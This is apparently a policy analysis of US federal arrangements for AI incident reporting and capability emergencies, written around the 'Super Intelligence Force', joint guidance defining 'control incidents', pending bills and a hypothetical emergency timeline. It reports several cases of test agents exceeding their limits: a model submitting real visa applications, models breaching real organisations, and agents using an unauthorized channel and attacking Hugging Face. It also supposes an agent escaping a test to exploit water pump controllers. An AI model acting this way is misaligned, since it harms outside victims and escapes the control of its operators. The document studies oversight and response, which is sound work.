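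The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. By that count, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The force must produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities.

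At the meeting, the force's members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." Biosecurity is outside the JCDC's remit. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Clayton and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael's job, the most relevant to an emergency, was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

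A month later, Michael was still trying to agree on reporting procedures with the companies. He described these efforts at a White House meeting on 12 November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account based on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic has a particular reason to care about the details because Michael is a Pentagon official and the company has had a dispute with the Pentagon.

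### Is reporting required?

The force took up its first case before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

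The notice came at least 130 days after the first application. The next day, the force said that developers had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated."

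They didn't name a penalty or explain how they would enforce the obligation. There was also no general federal law yet requiring developers to report these incidents. *United States*, a November summary by the lawyer Tam, found several proposals in Congress that would require incident reporting, but none had passed. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A developer told to report by the White House could reasonably question whether refusing would break any law.

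Congress may supply an answer. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Democrats won both chambers in November and have signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. The caucus would advise Congress on the causes of an incident, which would be useful afterward, but the developer would have one more group to brief.

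The starting point of a 72-hour limit would matter more than its length. If the limit ran from when the developer detected the incident, Anthropic could have complied in the Philadelphia case by telling the police around 1 October, only days earlier than it did. If it ran from when the agent acted, Anthropic would have been in violation before it knew about the incident. The second rule would be harsh, but it would give companies a strong reason to watch their agents more closely.

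### Why CISA's absence matters

CISA is not part of the force's announced leadership. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role on the day after the announcement, even though Trump had asked the force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that little had changed, and that experts warned the force could have trouble working with the companies that run infrastructure without CISA's help.

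Their worry makes sense given what CISA does. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and starts exploiting a flaw in the controllers that run water pumps. The developer could warn Michael's office, and the NSA could judge how serious the flaw was. But someone would still have to reach thousands of small water utilities, explain the problem to people who may not have a security team, and find out which utilities had already lost control of a pump. CISA and its ISAC contacts routinely do this work, and none of the force's four leaders runs an agency that does.

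If CISA learns of an emergency only after the senior officials have met, it will start calling utilities later and may not know enough to answer their questions. Its lack of a seat matters somewhat less because the force can still ask it for help, and Cairncross already coordinates cyber policy from the White House. CISA also has fewer people than it used to, so a seat alone would not get warnings to utilities faster.

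### The guidance on test environments

CISA helped lead the government's most practical response. On 16 October, the day after the force adopted its charter, CISA, the NSA and NIST's AI center published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson described CISA and the NSA as leading the work and called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. Several of its ten voluntary practices correspond closely to what had gone wrong.

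| What the agencies recommend | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Restrict agents' network access, preferably to an approved list of addresses, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway | Anthropic's three breaches, in tests connected to the live internet by mistake |
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | Hugging Face, where agents used an unauthorized message board |
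| Monitor for unexpected activity, and test whether the monitoring works | The false police tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days |
| Set up a way for outside victims to report incidents to the developer | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |

The agencies also want senior executives to accept the risk personally before a test starts or resumes, and they advise companies to bring in outside auditors. They caution against using AI systems to test safeguards by attacking them where a mistake could damage critical systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier that month that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models in their tests, because people couldn't read all the data.

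The most lasting part of the guidance may be its definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. A single event can be both, as with the Hugging Face attack, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

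This fills much of the gap in CISA's 2025 checklist. The visa applications fit the new definition even though the model didn't break into anything. The agencies also define a "near-miss," an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Hoefer argues that reports of near-misses would let officials see which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing.

The word "uninstructed" could cause arguments, though, because an action doesn't count if the operator or an attacker directed it. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation when they breached the three organizations. If a developer tells a model to break into a simulated company and it breaks into a real one, the developer could claim the model was following instructions. The better reading is that breaking into real companies was outside the task, especially as the agencies' examples of control incidents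 include exploiting a human error in setup. A company worried about its legal position might still prefer the other reading.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes another exclusion. If an agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. Mitiga's co-founder objects because the victim suffers the same damage either way. The distinction helps explain why an agent misbehaved, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to warn.

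Under the last three practices, the developer should coordinate with those affected by an incident, notify the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. Companies should meet any legal duty to report to CISA and voluntarily give details of control incidents and near-misses to the NSA and NIST's AI center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

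In October, developers had good reason to be confused about reporting. The force had said that reporting was an obligation, and a week later three federal agencies asked developers to volunteer much the same information. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital, the developer would have to tell the hospital, the NSA, NIST and perhaps CISA and the state of California. It would also have to tell the force, which did not have a reporting system yet. If the agent had found new software flaws during the break-in, Gold Eagle might ask for those too.

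NIST has plans that could make this simpler. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency wants to set up a permanent community of people who handle AI incidents, with exercises and workshops, and to revise its main incident response guide. One part of the revised guide would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans. The community would be meant to learn lessons and shape future guidance, so it would not replace an emergency channel. But its exercises could give developers and officials some of the practice that the JCDC's exercises offered in 2024.

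### The FTC's two roles

Developers also have to consider who will read their reports. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Four days later Trump made Ferguson, the commission's chairman, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson therefore helps run the body that wants developers to confide in it while his agency investigates whether some of them have broken the law.

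Hoefer explains why this would worry a company. A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but they could be just as useful to a regulator or plaintiff trying to prove that the company had been careless.

Ferguson might never use a report directly in a case. But after reading that a developer's engineers had raised concerns in May, he couldn't easily forget it when his staff decided which documents to demand. The company couldn't prove that the report had prompted the demand. The 2015 information-sharing law would probably not cover an account of the engineers' warnings.

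The Justice Department's role creates a similar difficulty, because information given to the Super Intelligence Force could easily reach prosecutors. On 5 November the department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department has since issued guidance for prosecutors who assess companies' compliance programs, EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reported. Officials highlighted controls on agents and independent testing. The guidance could help a careful developer by showing it what prosecutors want to see.

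There is a serious case for keeping the roles together, because officials have some reason to doubt that developers' goodwill is enough. In several of the summer's incidents, when the consequences of silence were uncertain, developers took weeks or months to give notice. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police and the State Department about their incidents within days of the FTC official's confirmation. The threat of enforcement may have prompted this, though Anthropic had detected the police tip in late September and might have reported it anyway.

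Ferguson's presence also makes an offer of leniency more believable, because he heads the agency investigating the developers. He attended the meeting on 12 November at which the force's officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The officials thought the existing standards might be discouraging companies from sharing important information, an unnamed official said in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

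The offer was a sharp change from the warning a month earlier, but it has limits. It was a recommendation to agencies, made in a private meeting. It concerned regulators, so victims could still sue and states could still enforce their own laws. Democrats in the new Congress could also demand the reports. A company's lawyers would probably want the terms in writing before letting engineers describe a serious failure frankly.

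Aviation has dealt with this conflict by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

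A similar division would probably suit AI developers better than the current arrangement. NIST could receive reports of near-misses and keep them from the FTC and the Justice Department. Break-ins with outside victims are closer to accidents, so the developer should have to tell the victim promptly and remain responsible for the harm. The government could still encourage prompt reporting by treating companies that report within days more leniently than those that wait. The main drawback is that enforcers might miss a pattern of carelessness visible only in near-misses, so NIST would need a rule for passing on the worst cases.

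Developers still share some discoveries with the government. On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that US developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies and companies studied the discoveries together and concluded that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat." The agencies did not name the affected systems.

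The discovery of a weakness in cryptography was closer to a capability emergency than any of the break-ins, and the companies appear to have told officials before attackers could benefit. CISA took part in the response, although it was not part of the force. But such a discovery is not misconduct, so the companies had much less to fear from reporting it than from reporting a break-in by one of their own agents.

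## Could a standing body handle a capability emergency?

The companies that told officials about weaknesses in cryptography had little to lose, but a developer that discloses a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model could lose a launch and perhaps its lead over competitors. Researchers began designing arrangements for this harder case in 2024, around the time of the JCDC's first AI exercise. Federal agencies have since built parts of what the researchers proposed, and members of Congress have drafted bills for more of it.

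### How the government would find out

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes an early-warning system loosely based on how researchers report software flaws. A developer or outside tester who found a dangerous capability would report it to a federal coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to people who could reduce the danger, such as staff at a health agency, a cloud company or a firm that makes DNA to order. The system is meant to give these defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

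One paper gives several reasons a company might not report a dangerous capability. The company might fear that a government office would leak its trade secrets. Its testers might also break the law by establishing that the model was dangerous. If a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons, for example, the person who prompted it could face criminal charges. Even a company willing to report had no obvious government office to contact.

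O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose a coordinator and strengthen the reporting rules, but Congress has done neither. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reporting system that Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force could become a coordinator of sorts. The agencies' October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, doesn't fill the gap. It defines a control incident by an agent's uninstructed actions, so it doesn't cover a model that does alarmingly well on a test its developer set.

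The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the bill that best fits a capability emergency. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate the most capable models, and their developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries. These include abilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure, chemical and biological risks, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. A company could file a preliminary report and add details later. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

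Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would make large frontier developers report critical safety incidents. It would also write NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorize $100 million a year for it for three years. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of frontier models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* expected House Democrats to oppose the draft to deny Republicans a success before the midterm elections. That reason no longer applies, but the limits on state law remain controversial.

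### Whether officials could check for themselves

Reports are much less useful if nobody in government can test them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) proposes that officials regularly interview employees of the leading developers, perhaps monthly, and place auditors inside the companies, much as nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. A new federal unit would forecast dangerous capabilities. Agencies would write and rehearse plans for particular emergencies and decide in advance what would trigger each plan.

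Wasil and colleagues pointed out that developers decided how much access government testers got, which is still largely true. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let NIST's AI center test their models before launch, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it had far less staff and computing power than the companies it was testing. OpenAI has also begun to host outside evaluators, whom Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded," but they aren't federal inspectors.

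Two bills would give CISA and the NSA more experts, but it would still be unclear which agency should test a worrying model first. The BRIDGE AI Act, which House Republicans introduced on 18 November, would have CISA run a pilot program to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, ExecutiveGov reported. The House Intelligence Committee has approved the other bill, which would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

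### Sharing between companies, and inquiries afterward

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from NIST's AI center and the National Cyber Director's office. Like the existing centers for banks and utilities, it would pass threat information to critical infrastructure companies. It is unclear whether the department has opened the center, and Gold Eagle now does part of its job. Neither is designed to handle a dangerous test result that involves no attacker or specific software flaw.

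In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" in frontier AI. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement gives a developer a way to warn its rivals about a dangerous capability. However, it is voluntary, xAI was not a member, and outsiders have little evidence of what the companies share. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had found that companies were reluctant to exchange test results because they feared losing trade secrets and were uncertain about antitrust law.

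The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill from October, would set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators under NIST, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Developers would meet the people they might have to warn, but the roundtable's members would write voluntary standards and have no duties in an emergency.

Two other bills would create boards to investigate incidents after they happen. The ROOT CAUSE Act, another of the four November bills, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board could investigate only if a majority of its members voted to, and it could not regulate companies or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would do much the same work as the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the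 Department of Homeland Security dismissed in January 2025.

A Senate bill from Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would run an anonymous system for reporting near-misses (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). AI companies now mostly investigate their own agents' break-ins, which critics consider a conflict of interest (SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). Markey's board would be more independent than one inside CISA, which might have to review CISA's own mistakes. But both boards would study major cyber incidents, and a dangerous test result might not count as one.

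The other two November bills are less relevant here. The AI INSIGHT Act would set security rules for AI agents on federal networks, and the SECURE IT Act would confirm the Department of Homeland Security's responsibility for the information technology industry.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The Republicans who wrote the November bills will then be in the minority, although the ROOT CAUSE Act has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres of New York. None of the published summaries describes a role for the JCDC.

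### Three weeks, day by day

Suppose that early in 2027 a developer tests an unreleased model against a simulated power company. The developer expected the model to shut off the electricity in about one attempt out of ten, but on Monday it succeeds in nine out of ten. Nobody has stolen the model or attacked anything, and the model did only what the testers asked. The developer plans to launch it in ten days, and two rivals are probably about three weeks from releasing models with the same ability.

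A race this close is realistic. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Mowshowitz noted that it matched Anthropic's newest model on one broad index of ability and was only three points behind on another.

| Task | Who has the information | Who has the authority | Who has the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (days 1–2) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Notify (day 3) | The developer | The developer; no federal law clearly requires a report | The developer, with NIST's AI center or the NSA to take the call |
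| Verify (days 4–8) | The developer has the model; the NSA has classified tests | The developer, which must grant access | The NSA and NIST's AI center, in limited numbers |
| Decide (days 9–10) | Officials know about threats; each developer knows its own model | Each developer for its own launch; the president for export controls | The Super Intelligence Force, using other agencies' analysts |
| Act (days 11–21) | Equipment makers and power companies | The owners of the equipment | Equipment makers, power companies and CISA |
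| Inform the public (by day 21) | The developer and the government testers | Nobody in particular | CISA and the developer |

The testers would first suspect a mistake, since the simulation might have a fault that made it far too easy. Ruling that out could take until Tuesday night. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the true success rate were one in ten, nine or more successes would occur in only about one of every 110 million sets of ten attempts. An auditor inside the company would know about the result on Monday, while an official who interviewed employees once a month would hear of it about two weeks later on average, when most of the lead had gone.

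On Wednesday the developer has to decide whom to tell. NIST's AI center is a natural first choice, because it already has a testing agreement with the developer. California's reporting law would probably not apply, since the critical incidents it covers are mostly cases in which someone has been harmed or a model has deceived its developer. Moran's bill would let the developer wait until the following Monday, by which time one of the three weeks would be over. The developer's executives might also remember that the government effectively banned two Anthropic models over a weekend in June.

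Wasil and colleagues considered a related emergency, in which AI is rapidly improving itself. They suggested that in the first 48 hours the government should halt development of the dangerous model, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Here the developer could pause its own work and lock down the weights on Monday without asking anyone. If it refused to pause, officials would have trouble forcing it to. Export controls restrict who may receive a model and would not obviously stop a company from training one.

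From Thursday, government testers need to find out quickly whether the model succeeds on a simulation it has never seen, whether someone with little skill could get the same result, and whether its safeguards hold. In a similar scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, CISA did this checking with testing capacity that Congress would first have to fund. In 2026 CISA waited two months for access to Mythos Preview, so the NSA and NIST's AI center are more realistic choices.

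The testers also need to know whether the rivals' models can do the same thing. They would have to run a test that works on all three models, because one company's tests often don't work on another's. Both rivals would learn from the request that somebody had found something. Officials could hide the request among several others, but the rivals would probably guess.

By the second Tuesday the government has its answer, and the launch is two days away. If the developer postpones its launch by eight weeks and its rivals don't wait, defenders get only three weeks before someone releases an equally dangerous model. Waiting longer than its rivals mostly loses the developer customers. To get defenders eight weeks, officials would have to persuade all three companies to wait, and for antitrust reasons they would probably have to ask each one separately.

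Nobody has clear authority to make the companies agree. The June executive order doesn't cover what to do about a bad test result, though the president could threaten export controls again. Whether a rival plans to publish its model's weights matters a lot, because no later order could recall them. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that developers of open models take part in Gold Eagle, but officials did not name them.

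If all three companies agree to wait, equipment makers can use the model to find flaws in their own products. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, agencies and the developer spent a year repairing infrastructure before an adversary caught up. Three weeks, or even eight, is not enough to update controllers across the power grid. Power companies could still cut off remote access to their most important equipment and prepare to run it by hand.

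The JCDC would be most useful here because its members include companies that make industrial controllers, and CISA and the ISACs know how to reach utilities. Andy Ogles, who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said in June that his panel would watch how well CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance for infrastructure operators (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). CISA could send utilities instructions without telling them how the model had carried out its attack.

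Someone also has to decide what to tell the public. Attackers would learn what to look for from an early announcement. But a leak is likely once hundreds of utilities have received urgent instructions, and the first public account might then come from an alarmed employee who knows only part of the story. CISA and the developer should have a joint statement ready before the instructions go out. It could cover what utilities are doing and when people will hear more, without details of the test.

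### If the danger were biological

If the model could instead guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer would still be the only one to know at first, but most of the arrangements described above would be irrelevant because they deal with cybersecurity. NIST's AI center could check the developer's finding, since its agreements extend to public safety, but it would need biologists whom the government trusts with dangerous details.

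Defenders could also do less in the time available. Makers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly, but nobody can vaccinate the public against a new virus in eight weeks. The response would consist almost entirely of withholding the ability, so officials would depend even more on the developers' agreement.

An AI system's ability to speed up AI research could be even harder to handle, because it's not obvious which agency is responsible. O'Brien and colleagues found that dangers such as autonomy and deception in AI systems don't fit well within any existing agency's responsibilities. Moran's bill does at least list AI that accelerates AI research among the things to report.

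### Three designs

| Design | Best case | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| The JCDC's voluntary model | The developer knows CISA's staff and calls at once; equipment makers and utilities get clear instructions within days | The developer calls late or leaves out the test results, and CISA cannot check what it hears |
| The 2026 White House arrangements | The NSA confirms the result in days, and the president's advisers persuade all three developers to wait | Officials improvise, restrict the company that reported, and leave its rivals free to release |
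| A small statutory body with mandatory reporting and cleared technical staff | The developer reports within two days; engineers test all three models and apply one rule to everyone | Congress defines the dangers too narrowly or underfunds the body, so it lacks the power or the people when it needs them |

The JCDC's model is weakest at the beginning of the three weeks, when the whole response depends on one company's willingness to talk, and strongest at the end, when many organizations have to act and most of them want to.

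The White House arrangements work well for making the decision, because senior officials can get three chief executives on the phone, but the rules for everything before that are weak. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, described the handling of new models as "seemingly haphazard" and reported widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent regulation. A company that had quarreled with the administration might expect worse treatment than its rivals for the same test result. The arrangements could also end when the next president takes office, or earlier.

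Congress could assemble most of a statutory body from bills that members have already written. Moran's bill would create the reporting duty, Markey's would grant subpoena power, and the Great American AI Act would provide the money. The main thing missing is a power to delay a release. Transformer reported that the current draft of the Great American AI Act would make developers hire licensed auditors but would not make them follow the auditors' advice. An aide to Trahan said the version they planned to introduce would make companies do whatever the auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That might include delaying a release, but a private auditor, rather than the statutory body, would order it.

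A narrower power would suit an emergency better. The law could let the body delay a release for two weeks while it tested the model, and require the president's approval for any longer delay. If the tests found no danger, the developer could launch. A false alarm would be expensive for the developer, but every rival would face the same rule.

A statute would not guarantee a capable body. A statute authorized the JCDC's planning office, but the JCDC still lost nearly all its contractors. The new body would need engineers whom AI companies would hire at much higher salaries. It would also need a way to add new dangers to its list without waiting for Congress.

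The statutory body looks best for detecting, verifying and deciding, provided Congress funds it properly. It could pass its warnings to CISA and the JCDC instead of building its own list of utilities. The White House would make the few decisions that only a president can.

### Does trust have to come first?

One argument for a voluntary body is that people share sensitive information with officials they already know. A developer's head of security who has spent two exercises with a CISA analyst will probably call sooner than one who knows nobody there. Other preparation also has to start early. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support thresholds at which companies would shift resources away from the riskiest AI research, but argue that this will be impossible to carry out unless the government starts preparing now. Christiano, who was head of safety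 at NIST's AI center until this year, thinks developers should probably slow down already, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

All this is a good reason to have a standing body, but a weaker reason to make it voluntary, because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also get to know the people they oversee, and their oversight is mandatory. The JCDC had years to build trust and held two AI exercises, yet it had no visible part in the response to Mythos Preview. Personal trust is also fragile, because the officials may leave and another part of the government can ruin it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Written duties would at least still exist after such a dispute.

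### Developers as the source of the danger

The JCDC treats its members as victims of attacks or as helpers. In a capability emergency, the company with the best information is also the one that built the dangerous system. It would have reasons to play down the danger, and its rivals on a joint call would have reasons to exaggerate it.

However, Microsoft is one of the JCDC's most useful members even though attackers exploit its software every month. Software companies have learned to cooperate with people who find flaws in their products, and O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal on that experience.

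But software companies cooperate partly because an outside researcher who reports a bug can usually publish it if the company does nothing for 90 days. With an unreleased model, the developer discovers the problem itself, so no outsider can set a deadline. Embedded auditors and legal protection for employees who report dangers would restore some of that pressure. Without either, a body for AI developers would have to take each company's word for what its models can do.

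### When waiting costs a company its lead

Voluntary cooperation is easiest when companies have little to lose by it. In August, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on cyber defense. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that the letter asks frontier developers for responsible access to models, funding and training, and for autonomous AI systems that people can trace and hold to account. The letter is an example of easy cooperation because none of these requests would make a company give up its lead.

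Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $300 million if its two rivals also wait, but $2 billion if either of them releases and takes its customers. The developer is willing to spend up to $1 billion to avoid a disaster, so it will wait only if it thinks there is at least a 59% chance that both rivals will wait. If it gives each rival an independent 70% chance of waiting, the chance that both wait is only 49%, and it will launch. All three companies could reason this way and launch, even though each would have preferred that everyone wait.

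Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage. But Anthropic seemed to be ahead at the time, and it could still sell the model to selected partners. A developer with two rivals three weeks behind would find the same choice much harder.

A voluntary body could still help by changing what each company expects. If trusted government testers confirmed that the developer's two rivals had paused, the developer might raise its estimate that each would wait from 70% to 90%. The chance that both would wait would then be 81%, easily enough for it to wait too. So voluntary coordination can work if every company mostly wants to wait but fears being the only one to do so. If one company would rather win, only a rule that applies to all of them will work.

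### Would compulsion make companies say less?

A company that has to report dangerous results may test less to avoid finding any, or have lawyers rewrite its engineers' findings. O'Brien and colleagues raised the risk that companies might report everything to be safe, burying the important report among hundreds of trivial ones. Like critics of regulation, Fist and colleagues also worry that officials might misuse a new regulatory body, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

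These are real drawbacks, but developers often stay silent under voluntary rules too. In the break-ins of 2026, some victims waited months for notice, and developers gave notice noticeably faster after officials threatened consequences. Voluntary reporting also favors the least scrupulous company, which can stay silent and keep its launch date while a more honest rival reports and faces government scrutiny.

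Congress could reduce the damage by keeping the requirements few. Developers would have to run a short list of tests before each launch and report any result above a set threshold within two days. They would be penalized for hiding a result but not for the result itself. The law could bar the FTC and the Justice Department from using these reports against them. Reporting anything else, including tentative concerns and near-misses, could stay voluntary. An engineer with an odd result and no proof could then call someone at NIST without first asking a lawyer.
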